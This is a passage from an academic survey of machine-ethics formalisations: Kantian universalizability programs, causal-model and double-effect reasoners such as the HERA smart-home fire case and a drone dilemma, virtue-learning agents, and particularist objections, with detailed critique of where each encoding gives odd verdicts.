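In Olson's second case, Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, so that she will get the job and keep it securely. The background facts are that another person wants to be hired over Karli, and that murdering a rival secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so murdering Jan is no longer a means to her end. The contradiction here depends on the universal law, because Karli's own maxim does not put her in danger.

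The result depends on the word "securely" in the purpose. A murder for revenge would be harder to forbid, since Karli would have had her revenge even if somebody killed her afterwards.

In the third case, Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. The program includes the premises that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help from others. Under the universal law nobody helps anybody, so Karli wills a world in which she is not alive. But by R4 she must be alive to will anything, so by R3 she also wills that she is alive. The rules don't specify times, so the universal law would also have stopped people from feeding Karli when she was a baby.

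Kantians distinguish perfect duties, which require people always to do or avoid something, from imperfect duties, which require them to adopt an end and act on it sometimes. Olson's logic sorts duties by the type of contradiction. If the agent wills both that the action causes the purpose and that it does not, the duty is perfect, as with false promises and murder. If the contradiction is about something that all willing requires, such as being alive, the duty is imperfect, so Karli must help some people at some point. *About the Groundwork* explains the difference in a similar way. The lying promiser defeats an end he happens to have, getting money, while the person who refuses to help defeats an end he necessarily has, his own well-being. Olson notes that philosophers disagree about which type of contradiction murder involves.

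The third verdict is also easy to overturn. If Karli refuses to help anyone in order to finish a novel, the universal law applies only to people who want to finish their own novels. Everyone else still helps, so Karli survives and the maxim passes.

Olson derives the positive duty from a definition. Doing something for a purpose is obligatory if not doing it for the same purpose is impermissible. Since refusing all help for the sake of leisure is impermissible, this follows:

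```
Obl(For(∃x Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli)))
```

The definition reverses the action but keeps the selfish purpose, so it gives Karli a duty to help someone in order to have time for leisure. Kant would not recognise this duty, because he wanted people to help others for the sake of the others' ends.

The formula can also lead to a conflict. By R6, someone who helps for the sake of leisure wills that helping causes leisure. If the program's background facts include that helping people takes up time and does not produce leisure, this maxim contradicts them and fails the test. Helping for the sake of leisure is then both obligatory and impermissible, which axiom D of standard deontic logic rules out.

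*Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* argues that Kant's tests alone cannot make any maxim obligatory. One view it disputes is that when a maxim fails, there is a duty to adopt its contradictory. Olson's definition is close to this view. Karli can avoid the forbidden maxim without adopting its contradictory, for instance by giving up on leisure. A more cautious program would report only that the maxim is impermissible.

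### Kroy's and Singh's formalisations

Moshe Kroy published a partial formalisation of Kant's first two formulas in 1976. As Singh describes it, the central idea is that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This principle resembles Gensler's universalizability axiom. It is much weaker than Kant's test, because a world in which everyone may lie satisfies it. Olson objects that Kroy formalised a version of the golden rule.

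*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three ways the categorical imperative might work: as a plain consistency check, as common-sense reasoning with defeasible rules, or as something like belief revision, where a reasoner adjusts a set of beliefs to keep it coherent. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) points out that Powers did not give the details of a formalisation or a program.

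Singh's formalisation of the first formula runs on a computer. It adds the universal law as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic, in about 100 lines of code for Isabelle, a program that helps people construct and check proofs. A maxim has three parts: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. Singh then defines the test in four steps:

1. A person wills a maxim if, in every possible world where the circumstances hold, the person does the act.
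2. A maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when the person wills the maxim.
3. A maxim is not universalizable if it is ineffective when everyone wills it.
4. Every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

The first definition treats a maxim as a description of behaviour, so it implies that someone who resolves to stop smoking and lapses once never willed the maxim. In *Formalizing Kant's Rules*, Evans, Sergot and Stephenson instead interpret Kant's rules as conditional imperatives, which are neither true nor false.

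Singh applied the system to lies and jokes. A lie is a known falsehood whose goal requires someone to believe it, while the goal of a joke does not require belief. Singh adds the background fact that if everyone utters the same falsehood, nobody believes it. This is more plausible than Olson's B3, because a single liar has no effect. The system proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

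It also permits lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Singh follows Korsgaard's argument that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so the maxim is one of lying to a liar. But according to a note in the code, the proof does not use the common-sense assumptions Singh took from Korsgaard, so it does not reproduce her argument.

Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant and ran them on three systems: the logic without any Kantian axiom, Kroy's version and her own.

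| Test | Passed by |
|---|---|
| The universal law is not already provable in the underlying logic | Kroy, Singh |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone | Kroy, Singh |
| Obligations never contradict each other | Singh |
| A duty to do A and B is equivalent to a duty to do A and a duty to do B | Singh |
| Actions that not everyone could do are prohibited | Singh |
| The system judges maxims, not bare acts | Singh |
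| It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promises | Singh |
| It can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | Singh |

Singh checked her system against these tests while building it, so a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. None of the tests requires the system to permit a harmless maxim, so a system that forbade too much could still score well.

Singh's system does seem to forbid too much, because of its definition of a well-formed maxim. Singh found that the universal law led to inconsistency for maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. The definition is meant to exclude them:

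```
Printed:    ∀w (¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A))
Intended:   ¬∀w (C → G) ∧ ¬∀w (C → A)
```

The intended version, where w stands for a world, means that the circumstances guarantee neither the goal nor the act. But C → G is false only when C is true and G is false. The printed version therefore means that in every world, the circumstances hold, the goal does not come about and the person does not do the act. Nobody in that position wills the maxim, so "everyone wills it" is false. The third definition has the form "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective", and an if-then statement with a false condition is true. So every well-formed maxim counts as not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it whatever its content.

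This undermines the proof that lying is prohibited, because the same reasoning also proves that joking is prohibited. The proof that joking is permissible can then succeed only if its assumptions contradict one another or the axiom. That proof cites neither the axiom nor the assumption about trust. Singh had confirmed that the axiom was consistent with a search tool, which found a model with one world and two people, but a consistent axiom can still forbid far too much.

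### The problem of describing maxims

All these systems take a finished maxim as input, so the person who writes it can change the verdict by wording it differently. Olson admits that Karli's murder of Jan may pass the test if someone describes it, accurately, as "destroying a collection of cells". This is because everyone who wants a job could destroy some cells, for instance by scratching an arm, without harming Karli's prospects. Olson calls this a sincere limitation and accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

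Someone can also cheat the test by adding specific circumstances to a maxim. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If only people called John Doe lied, people would still trust each other, so the maxim passes. Olson prevents this by leaving circumstances out of maxims, but some circumstances matter. In one of Olson's examples, a surgeon may cut into a willing patient because the purpose is to save the patient's life. The maxim contains only the cutting and the purpose, so both the maxim and the verdict are the same for an unwilling patient. To distinguish the two cases, the translator would have to include consent in the description of the action.

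Descriptions can also make harmless maxims fail. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) discusses "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th", which is innocent, although no bank could pay if everybody did it. The paper's solution is to reformulate such maxims, for instance by adding a condition. Olson's maxims have no place for conditions, but the result there depends on a detail of notation:

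```
withdrawAllOnApril15(account)      →  everyone empties some account on April 15th
withdrawAll(account, april15)      →  everyone empties some account on some date
```

In the first line the date is part of the action's name and stays fixed, so the banks run out of money and the maxim fails. In the second line the date is a separate name, which Olson's procedure replaces with "some date", and the maxim passes. A programmer could easily choose either notation without noticing a moral difference.

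In another of Singh's examples, a man plans to marry another man to share his life with him. If his maxim begins "When I am a man", it seems to fail the test, because if all men married men there would be no more children. Kantians reply that the correct maxim begins "When I love a man", and this one passes. To choose that wording, a program would have to know that people generally marry for love. Singh suggests that future systems might use rules about which circumstances are morally relevant, or learn to write maxims from data.

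Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, propose a stricter rule for writing maxims. They describe an action by the reasons for it, in the form "if these conditions hold, do this". An agent must be able to rationally believe that, if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way, those reasons could still hold and she could still act on them. A shoplifter who steals a watch because nobody is guarding it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did this.

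Hooker and Kim also require the conditions to be as general as the agent's real reasons. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren because heavy traffic would make him late for a meeting with his boss. Few drivers are in exactly that position, so the narrow rule passes. But if he would also use the siren when late to pick up his children, his real reason is that being on time is important. If all ambulance drivers acted on that reason, the city would monitor them and he could no longer get away with using the siren this way. John Doe fails for the same reason if he would also lie under another name.

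This is a good answer to invented conditions, but it requires knowing what the agent would do in other cases. Being able to inspect a machine's rules helps, but a programmer could write the narrow rule about meetings into the ambulance's software, and inspection would then reveal no broader reason. Hooker and Kim treat the programmer as the agent, so the test applies to the programmer's own reasons.

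### Treating people as means

Kant's second formula requires people always to treat humanity as an end, never merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen formalised it with causal models, which record what depends on what. They wanted an interpretation precise enough for a machine to use, and did not aim for a correct reading of Kant.

The modeller lists the agent's goals and marks which actions and results affect each person positively or negatively. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none does so negatively. There are two definitions of treating someone as a means:

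- Reading 1: the person is affected by the action, or by a result of it, that helps to bring about a goal.
- Reading 2: the person is affected by the action or any direct consequence of it, whether or not it helps to bring about a goal.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

| Case | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob gives Alice flowers only to please Celia, who likes to see Alice happy | Forbidden | Forbidden |
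| The same, but Alice's happiness is also a goal | Permitted | Permitted |
| Bob kills himself to escape pain | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bob has his leg amputated to survive | Permitted | Permitted |
| Someone diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Bob borrows money from Alice and plans to keep it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bob lets Alice drown | Permitted | Permitted |

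A utilitarian would approve of giving the flowers because everyone is happier. Under the Kantian principle, the action is wrong because Alice's happiness is only a means of pleasing Celia. This standard is demanding in ordinary life because a taxi passenger must count the driver's earnings among the goals of the trip.

The tram case shows the difference between the readings. Under Reading 1, the one person's death is a side effect, not a means, because it does not help save the five. Berreby and colleagues wrote a rule closer to Reading 2. It forbids any action that causes an event involving people unless that event is the action's aim. In their medical example, it forbids all three treatments because the doctor aims to cure and some patients die. It would even forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged, because leaving someone unchanged also involves a person and is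 not the aim.

Bob is permitted to let Alice drown because he is not using her for anything. To cover such cases, Lindner and Bentzen add a principle for imperfect duties, which requires choosing, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob then has to rescue her. Lindner and Bentzen leave unsolved another of Kant's examples, a man who neglects his talents for an easy life. The principle does not help there because laziness and hard work both have goals that benefit him.

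The first verdict on the drowning also depends on how the modeller writes one line:

```
drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue
drown := accident ∧ refrain
```

Bob either rescues Alice or refrains, so the two lines are true in the same situations. But in the model, something is a cause only if changing it alone would have prevented the result. With the first line, refraining is not a cause of the drowning, and both readings permit refraining. With the second line, refraining is a cause, so Reading 2 forbids it.

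The program's verdict also depends on which goals the modeller lists. In the model of the false promise, Bob's goal is to keep Alice's money forever, which affects her negatively. The model does not mention a promise or a false belief, so it would fit an ordinary theft equally well. If the modeller replaces this goal with two others, having $100 today and letting Alice enjoy being generous, one benefits her and neither harms her. The program then permits Bob to borrow the money, although he still does not intend to repay it.

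## Theories that judge intention and character

Lindner and Bentzen's program needs a list of goals because Kant's second formula depends on what an agent is trying to do. The doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad effects, also depends on this. The standard illustration uses two tram cases. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one, but wrong to push a heavy man off a bridge so that his body stops the tram. One person dies and five survive in both cases, so a utilitarian who counts deaths judges them the same way. The verdicts differ under double effect because only the push uses someone's death as a means of saving the five.

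Martin Bentzen, in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas* (2016), reduced the doctrine to a formula that is either true or false of an action. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, give it as five conditions, each of which needs something from the formal language:

| Condition | What the language needs |
|---|---|
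| 1. The action itself is good or neutral | A value for the action, apart from its effects |
| 2. The agent intends no bad effect | A mark on the effects that the agent intends |
| 3. The agent intends some good effect | The same mark |
| 4. No bad effect is a means to a good one | A causal order among the effects |
| 5. The good outweighs the bad | A common scale for good and harm |

A simple utilitarian program needs only the common scale. It could not check the fourth condition, because diverting the tram and pushing the man produce the same list of effects, in which one person dies and five live.

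### Causal models and the house fire

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), the system that runs Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian principle, gets the causal order from a causal model. The modeller lists the possible actions, the background facts and the consequences, and gives each consequence a mechanism, which is a formula for when it occurs. No consequence may depend on itself, directly or through other consequences. The modeller also gives each item a value and lists the intended effects of each action. The program then picks an action and works through the mechanisms to find everything that follows from it.

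Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that used this method and would not evacuate people from a fire. It ran on Juno, a new implementation of HERA. In slightly shortened form, the mechanisms are:

```
lights_on    := turn_on_lights
can_see      := lights_on ∨ daylight
leave_house  := evacuate ∧ can_see
danger       := fire
safe         := leave_house ∨ ¬danger
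```

The lights being on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a value of 10. Everything else has a value of 0.

As in Lindner and Bentzen's drowning case, one thing causes another only if the second would not have occurred without it. To test this, the program reverses the first item, ignores that item's own mechanism, and recalculates the rest. Suppose there is a fire at night, and the house turns on the lights and tries to evacuate everyone. If the program sets "lights_on" to false, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety. Because they have a negative value, condition 4 forbids the plan. The alternatives fail too:

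| Option at night | Result | Total | A condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Everyone stays in the burning house | 0 | 5 |
| Turn on the lights | People can see but stay inside | −1 | 5 |
| Try to evacuate | Nobody can see, so nobody leaves | 0 | 5 |
| Do both | Everyone gets out | 9 | 4 |

When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing, so everyone stays in the fire to avoid the moral cost of a light bulb.

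During the day, people can see without the lights. An evacuation then makes them safe without any bad effect, for a total of 10. If the house also turns on the lights, this is only a side effect, because people would get out anyway.

The printed model has two further faults, which Dennis and Fisher do not mention. First, the intended effect of turning on the lights is that they are on, which has a negative value, so condition 2 also forbids turning them on. Second, the only intended effect of evacuating is that people leave the house, which has a value of 0. Evacuating therefore has no good intended effect, and condition 3 forbids it even in daylight.

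The developers could not agree on what to do about the lights. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making the use of electricity a separate consequence:

```
electricity_used := lights_on
```

If the modeller moves the −1 to this new item, it no longer applies to anything that helps people escape. If the modeller also marks safety as an intended effect of evacuating, doing both at night meets all five conditions.

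This repair has a cost, because a modeller can do the same with the heavy man on the bridge:

```
man_hit     := push
man_dies    := man_hit
tram_stops  := man_hit
```

If the program sets "man_dies" to false, the tram still stops, so the man's death is a side effect and condition 4 allows the push. If the modeller writes "tram_stops := man_dies" instead, condition 4 forbids it. The first version is physically more accurate, since a body stops a tram whether or not the person survives, but it permits the action that the doctrine is famous for forbidding. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it arises for human judges as well. A better repair might be to apply condition 4 only to harm that someone suffers, and to leave costs such as electricity to condition 5. The modeller would still have to count being hit by a tram as a harm in itself.

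HERA's test for causes also goes wrong when an outcome has two sufficient causes. Suppose someone pushes two heavy men, and either man alone would have stopped the tram. Neither death was necessary, so neither counts as a means. Condition 4 would therefore forbid pushing one man but allow pushing two, even with "tram_stops := man_dies" for each man. Joseph Halpern, whose work HERA's test follows, has developed more complicated definitions of causation for such cases.

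### Changing the context

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) lets the model change with the situation. Each context consists of a condition, such as "day" or "fire", and a list of updates to the facts, values or goals. Before every decision, the agent returns to a default model and applies the updates for all the contexts it is in. For example, the day context adds the fact that people can see. Leaving the house normally has a small negative value, which the fire context sets to zero.

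That last update would matter a great deal under double effect. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), a set of slides for a talk, gives leaving the house a value of −1. At that value, leaving is a bad means to safety, so condition 4 forbids evacuation at any hour. The agents in the 2021 study used utilitarian or Kantian reasoning instead, and both always tried to evacuate the house in a fire.

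Contexts affected those agents' everyday choices too. When the children were noisy, the utilitarian agent turned on the games console if a parent wanted to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian agent turned it on only if the parent wanted to wrap presents, because the children would benefit from them. The Kantian principle can only rule options out. Under it, evacuating the house on a quiet evening is as acceptable as turning on the lights, so Dennis and colleagues had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the options it allowed.

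In an earlier version of the Christmas case, three theories lead to different choices. Video games are bad for the child but keep the child quiet. The utilitarian choice is to turn on the game, because the mother will then watch her favourite show, which has a higher value than wrapping presents. The Kantian choice is to turn on the game and remind her about the presents. According to Bentzen and colleagues, the double effect choice is to do nothing, because the other two options use something bad for the child to achieve something good. But doing nothing seems to fail condition 3, because the house intends no good effect by it. Doing nothing is the default when every other option is forbidden, as in the fire case.

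All these models cover a single decision. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extend the approach to plans with several steps.

### Beliefs and intentions in the language

In the house-fire model, intended effects belong to an action, so everyone who performs the action intends the same things. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, attach intentions to an agent at a particular time. They add operators for knowing, believing, desiring and intending to the event calculus, and they give an example of why ordinary predicates will not do:

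```
1   Knows(ann, killer(owner(knife)))     Ann knows the knife's owner is the killer
2   ¬Knows(ann, killer(moe))             Ann does not know that Moe is the killer
3   moe = owner(knife)                   Moe owns the knife
4   Knows(ann, killer(moe))              from 1 and 3
```

The first three lines describe an everyday situation, but ordinary logic allows replacing "owner(knife)" with "moe", which gives line 4 and contradicts line 2. Intention raises the same problem. A nurse who intends to give a patient the contents of a bottle does not intend to give poison, even if the bottle contains poison. The special operators block this kind of replacement.

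Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions resemble Bentzen's, except that no other rule may forbid the action, the net benefit must exceed a chosen threshold, and the agent must wish that the situation had not arisen. Their formal version omits the last condition because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

They also test differently for whether a man's death is a means of saving others. The program deletes every statement that mentions the man and checks whether the others still survive. In their simulations, a tram is heading for two people. When the agent diverts it towards a third, deleting the third person changes nothing for the first two, so the death is a side effect. When the agent pushes the third person in front of the tram, the deletion also removes the push, so the tram runs on and the two die. The program therefore permits diverting the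 tram and forbids the push. This test avoids the problem of closeness in the bridge case because it removes the person and not merely the death. But it is crude in other ways, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that it is less intuitive when both events involve the same object, although it still gives an answer. For example, if a bat hits a window and the window breaks, deleting the bat and the window leaves no window to break.

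The printed formula for net benefit does not fit these simulations. It adds up the values of the conditions that an action starts and subtracts the values of those it ends. Only deaths have a value, −1 each, and nobody is dead at the beginning, so no action could score above zero, and the threshold is 0.5. The two researchers simulated the tram both with and without the action, so they probably meant a comparison with doing nothing, in which one death instead of two is a gain of 1.

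The logic derives the agent's intentions from its duties. The agent intends to save the two people if it knows what situation it is in, believes that it ought to save them, and really ought to. For bad intentions, the program checks only that it cannot prove the agent has any, so a malicious agent passes if its description omits the malice.

Two machines can behave identically while only one complies with double effect, because their intentions differ. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies. An inspector therefore has to know what a system intends, and cannot infer this from its values alone. Most people would value winning a million dollars highly, but few intend to win it, because they know they probably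 can't. A planner with an explicit goal poses no difficulty, since the goal is its intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider verification impossible for a system whose workings are completely hidden.

Keeping intention separate from causation also lets a modeller drop one condition and keep the other. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, for example, permits some actions that use harm as a means, if the agent does not intend the harm. Under that doctrine, the smart home could evacuate people at night if the modeller did not mark the lights as intended.

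### The drone dilemma

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) compared three theories on a military case. A drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory. Before it arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can continue and destroy the launcher, but then the missile harms the civilians.

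The model describes each result with four facts: whether the civilians are safe, the drone is intact, the goal is achieved and the factory is safe. The three theories use these facts as follows:

- The utilitarian model prefers a decision if both its good facts and its bad facts are preferable to those of the alternative. If only one of these holds, the verdict is "undetermined".
- The deontological model ignores the facts. The modeller labels each decision good, neutral or bad, and the program rejects bad ones.
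- The double-effect model requires that the decision is not bad, that no bad fact is a means to a good one, and that the bad facts are proportionate to the good ones. It has no mark for intention, because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the drone never wants bad things to happen.

| Theory | Protect the civilians | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, people and goods not comparable | Undetermined | Undetermined |
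| Utilitarian, people rank above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how the program compares sets of facts |

Under double effect, the drone may not protect the civilians, because its own destruction would be the means of saving them. As with the house lights, this happens because the program treats damage to equipment as a harm like any other. Bonnemains and colleagues question this result, asking whether people should expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. Their rules can also leave no acceptable option. In the bridge case, the rules forbid pushing the heavy man because it is a bad act that uses his death to save the others, and they forbid doing nothing because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved.

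The modeller enters which single harms are proportionate to which single benefits, and the verdict on destroying the launcher depends on which criterion extends these entries to sets of harms and benefits. One criterion requires each harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit. The decision passes, because the modeller has entered harm to the civilians as proportionate to the factory's safety. The other criterion requires that, for each benefit, at least one harm is proportionate to it. The decision then fails, because harming civilians is not proportionate to keeping a drone intact. Oddly, it would pass this second criterion if the factory's safety were the only benefit, so adding a benefit makes the harm disproportionate.

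An earlier paper by Bonnemains and colleagues, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, reveals another oddity in the second criterion. Sam wants to steal a sweet. He considers guilt proportionate to having the sweet, but considers punishment disproportionate. The second criterion rejects the theft if he expects only punishment, but accepts it if he expects guilt as well, because one of the harms is then proportionate. The first criterion gives a more sensible answer, but it checks harms one at a time, so it would accept a thousand small harms for one sweet.

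Bonnemains and colleagues found that the modeller's own views enter the formalisation almost everywhere. The modeller chooses which facts to include and which of them are good. If the modeller had included people working in the factory, for example, ranking people above goods would no longer have settled the utilitarian verdict. That ranking also ignores the size of a harm, so a slight injury outweighs the loss of any number of factories. Whether a decision should be labelled good depends on context, since reporting a criminal is not the same as reporting someone to the authorities in 1945. In the drone case the modeller labelled both decisions good, so the deontological verdict only repeats the input. Double effect would have forbidden both decisions if the modeller had not entered harm to civilians as proportionate to the factory's safety. Bonnemains and colleagues argue that formalisation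 at least makes it possible to locate such judgements precisely. The drone case supports them, because a critic can trace each disagreement in the table to a specific entry.

They left out virtue ethics, partly because one generous act does not make the person who does it generous, so a formal model of virtue has to describe what an agent tends to do over time.

### Learning from people one admires

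One formal definition of virtue, from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, starts from the premise that some states of affairs are good and others bad. Loving what is good or hating what is bad is a virtue, and the reverse is a vice. Virtues are themselves good, so the definition applies to them too. For example, being glad that someone is kind is a virtue, and so is being glad about that gladness. In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) doubt that Hurka's account differs enough from consequentialism and do not see how to automate it.

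They start instead from Linda Zagzebski's theory that people learn what virtue is from exemplars, the people they admire. Someone can use the word "water" correctly without knowing its chemistry, by knowing which stuff the word refers to. In the same way, someone can understand "honesty" by pointing to honest people. Govindarajulu and colleagues turn this into a chain of definitions:

1. A learner admires another agent's past action if the learner is pleased and believes that the action's total utility is positive.
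2. An agent whom the learner has admired a certain number of times is an exemplar for that learner.
3. A trait is a pair consisting of a type of situation and a type of action. An agent has the trait if it has acted that way in enough situations of that type.
4. The learner adopts the traits it finds in its exemplars, and from then on acts that way whenever the situation arises.
5. A virtuous agent is an exemplar for enough others, and a virtue is a trait that enough virtuous agents share.

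To find traits, the program generalises from a few cases:

```
talkingWith(jack)  →  honesty
talkingWith(jill)  →  honesty
∀x (talkingWith(x) →  honesty)
```

In a small simulation, a seller truthfully describes one new item and one old one. From these two observations, an observer that already regards the seller as an exemplar learns a form of honesty and describes a third item truthfully when asked about it. Most machine learning needs far more observations. The program took 3.6 seconds. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), by Berberich and Diepold, considers learning by imitation from large records of what exemplary people did, but warns that the available data are probably too few and describe situations unlike today's.

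The definitions allow some strange results. Once the learner has an exemplar, it can adopt any of the exemplar's traits, not just the admired ones. If the honest seller always wears a hat to market, the learner can adopt that habit too. The formula for a virtue also leaves out the word "virtuous", so any habit that enough agents share counts as a virtue, including gossip. The trait from the simulation is narrower than honesty. The learner states what it believes if it also believes that saying so has positive utility, so the trait gives it no reason to tell an awkward truth when it doesn't expect any benefit.

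Utility also matters at the start of the chain, because the learner admires only actions whose results it believes are good. The doubt that Govindarajulu and colleagues raise about Hurka therefore applies to their own account, though they leave the nature and source of the utilities to future work.

### Virtues in a simulated world

Jakob Stenseke objects to relying only on exemplars, because people disagree about who is virtuous and an imitator may copy an exemplar's faults. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022) describes artificial agents that learn from the results of their own actions. The standard for these results is eudaimonia, the Greek term for flourishing, which the designer defines in the software as a goal, such as receiving more praise and less blame.

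The agents live in BridgeWorld, which has a central island and four others around it. Food grows on only one of the outer islands at a time. Each day the agents cross a bridge, collect food if they have picked the right island, return and eat. An agent without food starves. Any crossing may end in the water, where an agent drowns unless another one rescues it. Three situations call for a virtue:

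| Situation | Choice | Virtue | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent asks where the food is | Tell or lie | Honesty | Deceitfulness | Truthfulness at any cost |
| Another agent has fallen in | Rescue or ignore | Courage | Cowardice | Recklessness |
| Another agent begs for food | Give or ignore | Generosity | Selfishness | Selflessness |

The software represents each virtue as a number between −1 and 1, following Aristotle's idea that a virtue is a mean between two extremes. A simple threshold function combines this number with information about the situation to determine what the agent does. For example, a moderately brave agent might attempt a rescue unless the current is too strong. The software then makes the behaviour more likely in future if it brought the agent closer to its goal, and less likely if it didn't.

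Helping can harm the helper in two of the three situations, because a rescuer may drown and a giver loses food. An agent gains nothing in the short run by helping, but if nobody helps, more agents die. If all agents are selfless, some die in hopeless rescues or give away food they need, and in a mixed population the selfish agents exploit the selfless ones. Stenseke reports that the virtuous agents learned to handle these cooperation problems and showed the main features of virtue ethics: a character, stable dispositions, learning from experience and the pursuit of eudaimonia.

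The experiment shows that a few adjustable dispositions can produce cooperation without a rule such as "always rescue". Whether the dispositions are virtues depends on the agent's goal. An agent that seeks praise learns to do whatever the others praise, so in a population that praised successful liars it would learn to lie. Stenseke's general model could also include exemplars, which are agents that have the same goal and have achieved more of it. This definition makes exemplars easy to identify, but it would also make a successful liar an exemplar for anyone who shared the liar's goal.

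### Can examples replace rules?

Some philosophers would say that any attempt to write down a virtuous person's outlook must fail. The best-known argument is John McDowell's in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). A kind person reliably recognises what kindness requires in each situation. Suppose someone tries to capture this in rules, starting with "comfort people who are crying". The rule needs an exception for a person who would be humiliated if anyone noticed the tears, but another person would feel abandoned under that exception. McDowell holds that, however careful the author, there will always be further cases in which mechanically applying the rules seems wrong to the kind person. This need not mean that the kind person has changed their mind, because their view was never equivalent to a formula.

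McDowell rejects the objection that consistent behaviour must come from some rule, even if nobody has managed to state it. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two, continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is going on in the same way. No finite list of examples can rule out such a misunderstanding, and any further explanation could be misunderstood in a similar way. Even in arithmetic, people agree about how to continue because they share a sense of what counts as the same. The lack of a complete code is therefore no reason to think that virtue is irrational or arbitrary.

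Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy make a related claim, that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, my having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if you stole the book from a library. If all moral reasons vary in this way, no list of principles with fixed weights can be correct.

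Rosalind Hursthouse has defended virtue ethics against the charge that it gives no guidance. According to Stenseke, she argues that each virtue and vice supplies a rule, such as "do what is just". A person brought up to recognise justice can use such a rule, but a program would first need a definition of "just", which McDowell considers impossible to give.

The method of Govindarajulu and colleagues learns from examples, so nobody has to write the code, but what it learns is still a rule. After seeing someone be honest with Jack and Jill, the learner is honest with everyone, including a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. It needs examples of exceptions, and then of exceptions to those, so McDowell's argument applies to it in full.

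BridgeWorld's threshold functions have a different limitation. In a function of this kind, each input has a fixed weight. If the laughter of listeners counts in favour of telling a joke, it always does. But when a joke mocks another patient, laughter arguably makes it worse. To express this, a model needs a term for the combination:

```
score = laughter − mockery − 2 × (laughter × mockery)
```

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, a harmless joke that gets a laugh scores 1. A mocking joke scores −1 if nobody laughs and −2 if people do. Neural networks with several layers can learn such combinations by themselves. Marcello Guarini trained networks to sort cases into permissible and impermissible without giving them any principles. The particularists' main point is that the same feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, and learning can accommodate this.

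It is a weaker answer to the claim that no fixed list of relevant features is complete. If a network's input does not include whether the book was stolen, the network cannot learn from training that this matters. Language models avoid part of this difficulty because they take descriptions in ordinary prose, which can mention anything, but somebody still has to include the relevant details.

A trained network is also a mechanical procedure of a sort, although nobody could read its millions of numbers as a moral code. If one always agreed with a kind person, even in new situations, McDowell would have to give up the claim that mechanical procedures inevitably go wrong, or restrict it to rules that people can state. The training examples cannot establish this agreement, because many different networks fit the same examples and diverge on the next case, as the pupil did after 1000. People can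 find out which network has continued correctly only by asking those who already know what kindness requires.

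## Describing a case so that a program can judge it

A formalised theory returns no verdict until somebody describes a case to it. The description has to contain:

- the agents, meaning whoever acts and whoever the action affects
- the options, including doing nothing
- the facts at the start
- the causal links between actions and results
- the times of events, or at least their order
- the features that matter morally, such as a promise or an injury

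Encoders easily forget the option of doing nothing. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that deciding not to act is also a moral decision, in reply to some researchers who think that machines should not act on their own where people disagree about what is right. If a railway control system does nothing while a train runs towards five people, they die, so the encoder has to describe that result too.

### The trolley problem in three encodings

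In Rautenbach and Keet's version of the trolley problem, a control system can switch a train away from five people to a side track, where it will kill one worker.

The shortest encoding is a table of outcomes:

| Option | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The worker | The five |
| Do nothing | The five | The worker |

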